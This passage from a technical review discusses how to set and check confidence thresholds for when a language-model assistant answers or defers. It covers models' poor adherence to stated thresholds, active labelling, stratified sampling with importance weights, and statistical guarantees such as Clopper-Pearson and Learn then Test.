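Adding one line of formatting raised abstention by about 70 points, while a much stricter confidence threshold slightly lowered it. Up to 40% of one model's decisions were inconsistent with any fixed confidence, such as abstaining at a threshold of 0.75 but answering the same question at 0.9.

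The flat rates in the second row don't by themselves prove disobedience. A model that gave nearly all its answers less than an even chance of being right should abstain on nearly every question at all three thresholds, though it would be badly underconfident. Moon also asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled questions to recalibrate the probability it gave to "yes", and applied the thresholds to that probability outside the model. At 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. It answered 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly scored better than the extra line at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 could have been due to chance.

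Moon also ran a test in which models did not have to estimate their confidence. Each model was shown its own answer, told the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under a given threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. At least some of them seem to have trouble applying the threshold as well as estimating the probability, although others gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

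Differences between models also matter. According to Moon, four frontier models in a later study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, though, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Most likely, the prompt's wording largely determines how often a model abstains, and stronger models respond somewhat more to the threshold itself. Nobody has yet tested the different prompts on the same frontier models, which would show how much wording and model strength each contribute.

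Training can help, but Moon's results suggest that the improvement is fragile. After training to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75). But when Moon also asked for a reply of only a few words, that version went back to answering 93% of the questions at 0.75.

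### Stated confidence as a sign of commitment

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asks whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. Models first answered a question and stated their confidence, without knowing that they could later abstain. They then saw their answer again and chose either to commit to it, by showing it to an imaginary user, or to replace it with "I don't know".

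In four models that did not reason at length, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 when the models chose a verbal label such as "highly likely", and 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. Reasoning models showed the same pattern, with a higher AUROC for commitment in 15 of 16 combinations.

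A higher AUROC for commitment than for correctness doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 0.9 on half its answers and 0.6 on the rest, and commits only to the first half. Its confidence has an AUROC of 1 for commitment but only 0.70 for correctness, because 10% of the answers at 0.9 are wrong and 60% of those at 0.6 are right.

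Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. For verbal labels in the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This supports the view that stated confidence partly reflects a separate tendency to stand by an answer. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, where token probabilities are a poorer measure of correctness. In four of the seven combinations where both measures were available, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

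Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4 31B's internal state just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. The classifiers predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the internal state along a direction derived from stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. This partly answers the objection to the earlier steering experiment, because the direction was not derived from the probability of abstaining.

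An operator who sets a threshold on a model's stated confidence may therefore get largely the same choices the model would have made itself, including its mistakes. Token probabilities are probably a better score to set the threshold on when they are available and the model doesn't reason at length.

### How often models guess

Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test, which defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. The same calculation for Phase 2 of the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where the prompt encouraged abstention, gives 5% for DeepSeek, 19% for GPT-4o, 27% for Qwen 80B and 53% for Gemma 3 27B.

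A model that answers few questions can still be unreliable on those it does answer. DeepSeek abstained on 82% of the questions, but 23% of the answers it gave were wrong, not far below Qwen's 29%.

The rate also doesn't show whether a model abstains at the right point. Suppose the calibrated support assistant from the first section, with its 1,000 questions, follows its threshold perfectly.

| Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Hallucination rate |
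|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 400 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 54 | 160 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 118 | 0 | 100% |

Every decision in the table is correct for its threshold, but the rate ranges from 4% to 100%. A low rate may also come from excessive caution, since a model that never answers scores 0%. The rate counts a wrong answer given at 0.89 confidence the same as one given at 0.10, although for an operator with a threshold of 0.9, the first is a close call and the second is a serious failure. To learn how a model behaves near a threshold, an evaluator would have to ask the same questions under several stated thresholds and check whether the answers the model withholds as the threshold rises are the ones least likely to be right.

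## Which cases should be labelled to fill the gap?

An operator can fill the threshold band much faster by choosing which answers to label than by labelling at random. Suppose the support assistant's operator has 10,000 unlabelled questions from real customers, and the assistant's confidence is distributed as in the 1,000-answer test set. About 400 of the answers then fall in the band between 0.85 and 0.95. The operator can find them without any labels, because the assistant reports a confidence for every answer.

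If the operator labels 300 of the 400 and 240 are correct, accuracy in the band is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/300), or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval is 75% to 84%, which excludes the break-even accuracy of 90%. If the operator labelled answers at random instead, only about 12 of every 300 would fall in the band, so getting 300 from the band would take about 7,500 labels.

These labels may also show that the band is in the wrong place. If accuracy is 80% in the band and 98% above it, true accuracy probably passes 90% at a confidence of about 0.95. An operator who wants to move the threshold should label answers on both sides of 0.95 next.

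There is little point in locating the crossing exactly. About 60 labels are typically enough to tell an accuracy of 80% from 90%, but telling 88% from 90% takes about 1,000. The regret from answering instead of deferring is also smaller near the crossing, at 0.2 per question when accuracy is 88%, compared with 1 when it is 80%.

### Different goals need different samples

The best sample depends on what the operator wants to know.

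- To estimate overall accuracy, the operator needs labels from the whole pool, with more from groups that are large or have mixed results.
- To estimate calibration at every confidence level, the operator needs enough labels at each level, including the rare ones.
- To find where true accuracy crosses the threshold, the operator needs labels only where the crossing might be.

Uncertainty sampling, a common method, picks the cases a model is least sure about. With two possible answers, those are the cases where it is right about half the time. If the 1,100 lowest-confidence answers in the pool are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.85, the 300 closest to 0.5 lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant should defer all of these unless it is underconfident by more than 0.3, so labelling them would almost never change a decision. They would be the right cases to label if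 the threshold were 0.5.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Active Learning for Binary Classification with Abstention*, choose labels based on the threshold instead. If abstaining on a yes-or-no question is penalised a tenth as much as an error, the system should say "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.9, say "no" when it is below 0.1, and abstain in between. Their algorithm divides the possible inputs into cells and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of "yes" in each. A cell remains a candidate for labelling only while the interval between its bounds contains 0.1 or 0.9, because the right decision there is still unclear. A cell with an interval from 0.3 to 0.7 gets no more labels, although its answers are very uncertain, because the system should clearly abstain there. The algorithm picks the candidate with the widest interval and labels a case in it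 or, if the cell already has enough labels for its size, splits it in two.

Shekhar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra loss from imperfect knowledge with this method. As labels are added, that limit shrinks faster than the known limits for randomly chosen labels. The size of the advantage depends on the problem. Suppose the only input is a single number, such as confidence, and favourable assumptions hold about how smoothly accuracy varies and how cases are spread. Eight times as many labels then reduce the limit to about a quarter of its earlier value with random sampling, and to about an eighth with their method.

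### Stratified sampling and weights

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, or strata, takes a random sample from each and combines the results in proportion to the size of the groups. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the labels so as to estimate the overall average as precisely as possible:

labels for a group ∝ number of cases in the group × standard deviation of the results in it.

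When each answer is scored as right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's accuracy. It is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.14 when p is 98%, so a group in which nearly all answers are right needs fewer labels for its size.

An operator who wants to know the accuracy of each group needs a different allocation of labels. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) minimises the average squared error of the groups' estimates, weighted by group size. Each group's number of labels is then proportional to √(share of cases × p(1 − p)), where p is the group's accuracy. The table compares four ways to allocate 300 new labels, assuming the assistant is right on 60% of its answers with confidence below 0.85.

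| Plan | Labels above 0.95 | Labels in the band | Labels below 0.85 | Standard error, overall accuracy | Standard error, accuracy in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 255 | 12 | 33 | 1.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Neyman allocation | 189 | 25 | 86 | 1.1 points | 8.0 points |
| Accuracy of each group | 104 | 65 | 131 | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Band only | 0 | 300 | 0 | no estimate | 2.3 points |

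Neyman allocation estimates overall accuracy as precisely as 540 random labels would, but it puts only 25 labels in the band. The table's figures also depend on the operator already knowing each group's accuracy. In practice, the operator has to guess it from confidence or a first batch of labels, and a poor guess reduces the gain.

The operator has to reweight a non-random sample before calculating any figure for the whole pool. The original 1,000 labels and the 300 from the band together include 1,171 correct answers, or 90.1%, although the assistant's overall accuracy is 93.1%. Expected calibration error would also be wrong. The band now holds 26% of the labels, so its 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy would add 0.026 instead of 0.004. Weighting each group by its share of the pool corrects both figures.

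The accuracy measured on labelled cases needs no correction if the operator chooses them by confidence alone and samples at random inside a narrow band, but it does if anything else affects the choice. Suppose a larger model disagrees with the assistant on 30% of the band's answers, and the assistant is right on 50% of those and 93% of the rest. The assistant's accuracy in the band is about 80%. If the operator takes half the labels from the disagreements because they look more interesting, the unweighted accuracy on the labelled cases will be about 72%.

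Importance weights remove this bias when each case has its own chance of selection. A case that was twice as likely to be picked as under random sampling counts about half, and one that was a tenth as likely counts about ten times. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a version called LURE that allows for the pool shrinking as cases leave it:

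weight of label m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the probability with which the method drew the case it chose at step m. Under random sampling, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the operator buys 300 labels from the pool of 10,000 and the first case drawn was a tenth as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, its weight is 9.7. An error on that case counts as almost ten errors, so weights can remove the bias and still leave a very noisy estimate.

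### Active testing of language models

Active testing means choosing which test cases to label so that a few labels give a good estimate of a model's performance. A second model, the surrogate, usually helps predict where the tested model will do badly.

Berrada and colleagues give the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and don't update it afterwards. The method is most likely to pick cases where the surrogate predicts a high loss for the tested model, typically because the two models' predictions differ. In tests with Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks, the squared error of the estimated loss was 32% lower than with random labels in the median setting, and typically 25% to 50% lower. Under random sampling, doubling the labels halves the squared error, so a 32% reduction is equivalent to needing roughly a third fewer labels. The surrogate could be a tenth of the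 size of the tested model. An operator runs the procedure only once, so Berrada and colleagues also estimate its error from that single run. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

Active testing failed in one setting because of incorrect labels. A 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for testing a model of the same size on film-review sentences. Of the 136 sentences with the highest loss, 67% were mislabelled, and removing all 136 fixed the problem. Label quality matters even more for an operator with a threshold of 0.99. If 1% of the labels are wrong, an assistant that is right 99% of the time appears to be right only about 98% of the time, and the operator would defer answers that meet the threshold.

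In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. They turned each question into a statement based on the option that the tested model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated second most likely, and the model judged whether the statement was true. Averaged over three question sets, their best selection rule reduced estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling. Picking the statements the model was most uncertain about gave an average error 88% higher than random sampling. By the published formula, the score used in the best rule rises as the model becomes more confident in either verdict, although the paper describes the score as giving less weight to overconfident answers. If the formula is right, the gain came partly from checking confident answers more often.

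Importance weights worked less well when models wrote out full answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried LURE with two measures of uncertainty, and neither beat random sampling. They attribute this to the weights becoming very large when the surrogate has low uncertainty about a question that is hard for the tested model.

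Liu and colleagues therefore switched to strata. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers vary in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. They then divide the labels among the groups approximately by Neyman's rule, estimating each group's standard deviation from the agreement between the smaller model's answers. This estimate can't exceed 0.5, and they add 0.75 to it, so no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be labelled as any other.

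| Question set | Random labels | Labels with strata | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

A better allocation within the same strata could hardly improve on this result. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the method reduced squared error by 16% on average, while the ideal Neyman allocation, calculated from the true standard deviations, reduced it by 17%. The much larger saving in the assistant's example, from 540 labels to 300, comes from groups with very different accuracies. A smaller model's uncertainty probably separates a larger model's right and wrong answers less well than those groups do.

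All three papers estimate average loss over a pool, and none measured calibration near a threshold. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues came closest. They tested how well their true-or-false version separated right answers from wrong ones among answers with confidence of at least 0.7, and AUROC rose slightly on all three question sets (e.g. from 0.687 to 0.721 on medical exam questions). But AUROC measures only how well answers are ranked, so this result doesn't show whether answers with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

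For a band around 0.9, an operator may not need a surrogate, because choosing answers by confidence already yields 25 times as many labels there as random sampling. Active testing looks more promising for a threshold of 0.99, where the operator has plenty of answers but few errors. Suppose 1% of the answers above 0.99 are wrong, and a second model disagrees with 5% of the answers, which contain 60% of the errors. Neyman allocation would then put 63 of 300 labels on the disagreements, and the estimate would be as precise as one from about 490 random labels. That is still far too few to settle whether accuracy is slightly above or below 99%.

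### Active Bayesian Assessment

Ji and colleagues' method, Active Bayesian Assessment, chooses after each label which bin the next one should come from. It represents what the operator knows about each bin's accuracy as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, roughly the counts of right and wrong answers so far. Before any labels arrive, it gives each bin the equivalent of two answers, split according to the bin's average confidence. The threshold band has an average confidence of 0.9, so it starts with 1.8 right and 0.2 wrong. The original 40 labels bring those counts to 33.8 and 8.2.

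One round then goes as follows.

1. The method draws a random accuracy for each bin from its Beta distribution. Choosing on the basis of such draws is called Thompson sampling.
2. Treating the drawn value as the bin's true accuracy, it calculates how much one more label should reduce the variance of the bin's estimate, and multiplies this by the bin's share of cases.
3. It picks the bin with the largest result, and the operator labels a random case from that bin.
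4. It adds the outcome to the bin's counts.

The table shows a possible round for the assistant after the original 1,000 labels, assuming an average confidence of 0.99 in the top bin.

| Bin | Share of cases | Right and wrong | Drawn accuracy | Expected gain (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 85% | 835.0 and 17.0 | 0.981 | 0.02 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 4% | 33.8 and 8.2 | 0.760 | 2.8 |
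| Below 0.85 | 11% | 67.2 and 44.9 | 0.620 | 2.1 |

The band has the largest expected gain, so the next label goes there. If the labelled answer is wrong, the band's counts become 33.8 and 9.2, and its estimated accuracy falls from 80.5% to 78.6%. The next round starts with new draws. Draws for a bin with few labels vary widely, so the method is less likely to go long without choosing that bin after an unlucky start.

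Over 300 rounds, about 110 labels would go to the band and about 190 to answers below 0.85, which the assistant defers anyway. This split is sensible for estimating every bin's accuracy but inefficient for checking the threshold. The operator can change the goal by replacing the calculation in step 2, as Ji and colleagues do to find the least accurate or worst calibrated group. For deferral, the new calculation could measure how much a label reduces the expected loss from being on the wrong side of the threshold. At the start of this round, the band's accuracy has about a 4% chance of being above 0.9, while the other two bins are almost certainly on the side where they seem to be, so nearly every label would go to the band. Ji and colleagues didn't test this kind of rule.

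They tested how well the standard method estimates expected calibration error (ECE) for older image and text classifiers, using ten bins. With 100 labels, the estimate for ImageNet, a large image set, was off by an average of 66% of the true ECE when the examples were chosen at random and the prior was uninformative. Basing the prior on the model's confidence reduced this error to 41%, and also choosing the examples actively reduced it to 22%. Compared with random choice under the same prior, active choice reduced the error on three of the five datasets and increased it on the other two. On one of those two, a set of posts from online discussion groups, the error rose from 22% to 29%. These results are for overall ECE, so they don't show how well the method would measure calibration near a threshold.

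Labels can also help train a better-calibrated model. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, estimate how miscalibrated an image classifier is on each unlabelled picture by comparing its prediction with the labels of pictures that received similar predictions. They add the pictures with the largest estimated calibration errors to the training set, breaking ties in favour of the least confident predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the final ECE was 0.261, compared with 0.287 for random labels and 0.270 for the next best method. Setting aside a fifth of the labels for temperature scaling produced worse accuracy and calibration than their method, because the model had fewer pictures to learn from. Here too, ECE was measured over the whole scale, and 0.26 is still very high.

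### Labels missing because of past decisions

When a deployed system defers a case, a reviewer works out the right answer, so the case gets a label without extra work. The cases the system answers usually get none. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant's operator would collect thousands of labels below 0.9 and could find out whether the threshold should be lower. Those labels contain no direct evidence about whether answers above 0.9 are good enough. Accuracy just below the threshold may be a fair guide to accuracy just above it, but it is a poor guide to accuracy at 0.99.

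A system that learns only from deferred cases can also get stuck with a wrong estimate of its accuracy. Suppose answers at one confidence level are right 70% of the time and the threshold is 75%. The first three answers reviewed have a 34% chance of all being correct. A system that uses the simple average would then estimate its accuracy at 100%, stop deferring at that level and never get the labels that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues observed this failure in simulations. Over 100 runs with a small Qwen model on mathematics questions, total regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that deferred least tended to have the highest regret.

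The proposed remedy is to compare the threshold with a lower confidence bound on accuracy instead of the average. A level with few labels has a low bound, so the system keeps deferring there and collecting labels. In the same simulation, this reduced average regret from 1,141 to 298, and a less cautious bound reduced it to 115. However, the system is slow to stop deferring. If it will handle 100,000 questions, the standard bound exceeds 0.9 only after 133 correct answers in a row. Once a level has passed, the system stops collecting labels there, so it wouldn't detect a later decline in accuracy.

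To keep learning about the answers the assistant gives, an operator has to audit some of them at random. A flat audit of 3% would cover 261 of its 8,700 answers in the pool, but only 6 of those would have confidence between 0.9 and 0.95. Auditing half of the 200 answers in that range and 2% of the 8,500 above it takes 270 labels and puts 100 of them near the threshold. When calculating overall figures, the operator counts each audited answer near the threshold as 2 and each one above 0.95 as 50. Every answer must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't make up for a group that nobody checks.

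Audits near the threshold also have a low net cost if the reviewer checks the answer before the customer sees it, because the audit can prevent an error. At 98% accuracy, an audit costs 1 and saves an average of 0.2, for a net cost of 0.8. At 91%, the net cost is 0.1. If accuracy turns out to be 80%, the audit saves an average of 1 more than it costs.

### Questions written for the test

An operator with no real questions yet, or very few in the band, could write harder ones to fill it. This is risky because accuracy at a given confidence depends on the kind of question. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was apparently about as confident on short factual questions as on medical exam questions, but far less accurate on the factual ones. At a confidence of 0.9, a model's accuracy on the written questions could therefore be very different from its accuracy on customers' questions.

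The way writers select questions can make this worse. Suppose a writer drafts 100 questions that the assistant answers with about 0.9 confidence, getting 80 right. If the writer keeps all 20 failures but only 20 of the successes, because the others seem too easy, measured accuracy falls to 50%. The assistant then looks badly overconfident on the test, although its behaviour with customers has not changed. Selecting real questions by confidence avoids this problem, because the operator chooses them without knowing which answers are right.

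None of the labelling papers compares written questions with ones from real use, so an operator who relies on written questions should check them against real ones. If accuracy in the band is 60% on written questions and 80% on real ones, about 60 labels of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference. Until the operator has made that check, written questions are better for finding kinds of mistakes than for setting the threshold.

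## How can a threshold be set from few labels, and when does it stop holding?

The simplest way to set a threshold from labelled answers is to choose a target accuracy for the answers the system gives, such as 95%, and pick the lowest threshold that meets it on the labelled set. That threshold gives the highest coverage, but it often misses the target on new data.

Suppose the target is 95% accuracy and the true accuracy above some threshold is 94%. An operator who labels 200 answers above that threshold will measure 95% or more about a third of the time. The operator tries many thresholds, so one that is slightly too low can easily pass by luck, and the rule then picks it. Brom argues that a threshold chosen this way should miss its target about half the time. The search stops where measured accuracy first reaches the target, and true accuracy there is about as likely to be below the target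 as above it.

The error rate among accepted answers also doesn't always rise as the threshold falls, as *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) notes in a study of medical questions. If 6 of the 100 most confident answers are wrong but only 2 of the next 100 are, accepting the second group lowers the error rate from 6% to 4%. A low threshold can therefore meet the target after a higher one has failed. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact example in which a slightly more careful rule fails for this reason. The rule requires at least one error fewer than the target allows, but its error rate is still too high on average, even when the labelled and new cases come from the same distribution.

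### The Clopper-Pearson bound

A safer rule is to accept a threshold only if a cautious upper bound on its error rate meets the target. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues apply it to answers from language models. For a threshold fixed in advance, the bound works as follows.

1. Count the labelled answers above the threshold, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
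2. For each possible true error rate r, calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers.
3. Find the r at which this probability falls to δ, usually 5%. That value is the bound.

If the true error rate were above the bound, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. With 10 errors in 200 answers, the measured error rate is 5% and the bound is about 8.3%. In the 1,000-answer example, 21 of the support assistant's 870 answers with scores above 0.9 were wrong, which gives a measured error rate of 2.4% and a bound of 3.5%.

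### Learn then Test

The bound applies to only one threshold, so an operator who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient has 20 chances to be misled. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating the choice as a series of hypothesis tests.

1. The operator lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each candidate, the operator assumes that accuracy above it falls short of the target, and calculates a p-value. This is the probability of seeing so few errors if accuracy were exactly at the target.
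3. The operator chooses among the candidates whose p-values are low enough, after allowing for the number of tests.

The Bonferroni correction makes that allowance by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. Fixed-sequence testing is usually better for thresholds. The operator tests each candidate at the full 5%, starting at the highest threshold and moving down until one fails. This needs no correction because the operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. An earlier method, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), repeatedly halves the range of candidates and divides δ among the steps, so 1,000 candidates require ten tests at 0.5% each.

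The table shows fixed-sequence testing on the assistant's 1,000 labelled answers, with a target of 95%. The calculation assumes that the errors below 0.85 are spread evenly.

| Threshold | Answers above it | Wrong | Measured accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 99.0% | under 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 850 | 17 | 98.0% | under 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 870 | 21 | 97.6% | under 0.001 |
| 0.85 | 890 | 25 | 97.2% | 0.001 |
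| 0.75 | 910 | 33 | 96.4% | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 930 | 41 | 95.6% | 0.23 |
| 0.55 | 950 | 49 | 94.8% | not tested |

The lowest threshold that meets the target on the sample is 0.65. Learn then Test returns 0.75, so its guarantee requires 20 extra reviews per 1,000 questions.

### Poor answers behind a good average

In this example, the answers with confidence between 0.75 and 0.85 are right only 60% of the time. They are accepted because the test pools all 910 answers, and the 850 most confident ones raise the average enough to meet the target. At the assistant's prices, each of these less certain answers costs 4 on average, while a review costs 1. A threshold of 0.75 costs 420 per 1,000 questions, while 0.95 would cost 320. The guarantee is valid, but it covers only average accuracy, not whether the least certain answers are worth giving.

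An operator who cares about those answers can test them separately. To show that accuracy in a narrow band is above 90%, the operator needs at least 29 labelled answers from that band, and more if any of them are wrong.

Brom compared the two kinds of rule on forecasts of whether 1,428 monthly data series would rise or fall. With a 70% accuracy target, thresholds based on overall accuracy in earlier months missed the target in 33% to 50% of later months. Rules that checked each confidence band separately never missed it, but they acted on only 282 to 382 of every 1,000 forecasts, while the overall thresholds acted on 763 to 828. The separate checks succeeded partly because they required 70% accuracy in every band, which is stricter than the target.

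### The minimum number of labels

Even a perfect record proves little if it is short. Brom tests a Bayesian alternative to Learn then Test, the Beta rule, which gives a simple formula for the minimum. The rule starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n right answers and no wrong ones, the probability that true accuracy is below a target a is a^(n+1). The rule accepts a threshold only if this probability is at most 5%, so

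a^(n+1) ≤ 0.05, which rearranges to n ≥ ln 0.05/ln a − 1.

The Clopper-Pearson bound leads to almost the same numbers.

| Accuracy target | Beta rule, no errors | Clopper-Pearson, no errors | Clopper-Pearson, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58 | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 298 | 299 | 473 |
| 99.5% | 597 | 598 | 947 |

These figures are minimums and count only answers above the threshold. A system that is right 98% of the time has only a 31% chance of answering 58 in a row correctly. It needs about 230 labelled answers to have an 80% chance of passing the Clopper-Pearson test for 95%.

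*Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that label data automatically when their confidence is high enough. These systems pick the lowest threshold at which the measured error plus a margin for chance stays within a limit, ε. The number of labels guaranteed to be enough grows with 1/ε². A limit five times as strict therefore requires 25 times as many labels, whereas the minimum in the table rises only about fivefold. This guarantee covers the worst case, so in practice an operator probably needs a number between the two.

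In Shen's tests, 200 labels were rarely enough to certify a threshold. Shen applied the Clopper-Pearson bound to 200 labelled questions for each of the 22 combinations of small model and question set, dividing δ among all the confidence levels the model had used. Only three combinations got a threshold when the error limit was 20%, and none did when it was 10%. At the 20% limit, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the science questions and 43.6% of the questions about misconceptions without deferring, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% of the science questions.

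Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.1% of the science questions it answered in the test set, so it met the stricter limit of 10%. But to pass a single test against that limit, a model can make at most 12 errors in 200 answers, or at most 8 if the operator divides δ among 20 thresholds. A model with an 8.1% error rate would make about 16. It would need roughly 1,450 labels for an 80% chance of passing even the single test.

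Extra labels can't help a system that makes too many errors to begin with. Suppose a system is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the limit is α. Even if it deferred only wrong answers, it would have to defer a share d large enough that

(μ − d)/(1 − d) ≤ α, which rearranges to d ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that this minimum applies to every valid method, however many labels it uses. Llama 3.1 8B got 24.2% of Shen's science questions wrong, so with a 10% error limit it would have to defer at least 15.8% of them. It would actually have to defer many more, because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In one of Brom's tests, models rated political claims on six levels of truthfulness, and no method found a threshold that met a 90% target. The commercial model Jev got only 45% of its 20 most confident answers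 right.

### Brom's audit

Brom's audit from October 2026 measures how often each method misses its target. It covers Jev and several versions of Laya, an open-weight decision model. Most of the tests use MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant, and the model has to pick the user's intent from five options. Brom treated each set of test items, usually 2,000, as the whole population and drew thousands of labelled samples from it. Brom then set a threshold on each sample and checked the threshold's true accuracy on the full set. A method failed an evaluation if it missed the target in clearly more than 5% of the samples.

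Picking the lowest passing threshold failed 147 of the 190 evaluations. Learn then Test failed none and the Beta rule failed one. However, the more cautious methods answered fewer cases.

| Model | Answers per 1,000, lowest passing threshold | Answers per 1,000, Beta rule | Answers per 1,000, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 659 | 494 | 478 |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 737 | 686 | 652 |
| Laya, as released | 277 | 162 | 89 |

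The Beta rule lets the system answer more often because it checks every threshold and selects the lowest one that qualifies, even if a higher one failed. For the same reason, it lacks the guarantee of Learn then Test. An operator can run both searches on the same labels, and has reason to be suspicious if the Beta rule's threshold gives much higher coverage.

Whether the Beta rule's caution is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than a review. Compared with the lowest passing threshold, the rule required about 14 extra reviews for each error it avoided with the fine-tuned Laya, and 78 to 92 with Jev. If an error is ten times as bad as a review, as it is for the support assistant, the caution isn't worthwhile in either case.

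The evaluations also assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Brom checked this on about 3,000 further Portuguese items and 3,000 English ones from the same collection. Both Learn then Test and the Beta rule failed in two of six cases. In one, the fine-tuned Laya's overall accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original items to 96.5% on the new ones, which made Learn then Test miss a 99% target in 30% of samples and the Beta rule miss it in 41%. In the other, overall accuracy hardly changed but confidence ranked the new items differently, and Learn then Test missed a 95% target in 6.1% of samples, slightly above the permitted 5%.

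### What ten labels can do

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) seems to contradict these label counts. The study used Jev to detect failures in other models' output, such as flattery or compliance with harmful requests. At the default threshold of 0.5, Jev's median F1 score over the benchmarks was 0.706. Choosing a threshold for each benchmark with only ten labelled cases raised this to 0.793, and using many more labels raised it to 0.822. Ten labels therefore gave about three quarters of the gain achieved with many more.

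The two results are compatible because F1 is a much easier goal than a guaranteed error rate. It is calculated as

F1 = 2 × hits/(2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

If a detector flags far too few cases, moving its threshold to roughly the right place improves F1 a great deal, and a few labeled examples can show which way to move it. Most of the gain came from four benchmarks where Jev ranked cases well but scored them far too low. On benchmarks with validated labels, the default threshold was already good, and tuning it on ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labels can guarantee very little, since even ten correct answers in a row support a claim of only about 74% accuracy.

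F1 also does not account for how bad an error is compared with a review. When Brom chose Jev's threshold to maximise F1, counting each correct answer given as a hit, the model answered 972 of 1,000 Portuguese requests and got 39 of them wrong.

An operator with few labels and known costs may do better to set the threshold with the cost formula than to tune it. For the fine-tuned Laya, with errors 100 times as expensive as reviews, a threshold tuned on 1,000 labelled cases gave an average cost of 0.90 per case, against 0.59 for the formula. The tuned threshold depended on a handful of errors. With errors 10 times as expensive as reviews, tuning was slightly better for Jev, at 0.234 against 0.248. But the formula needs calibrated confidence. For one version of Laya at the same 10 to 1 ratio, the formula's cost per case was 0.99 before temperature scaling and 0.79 after.

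### Recalibrating near the threshold

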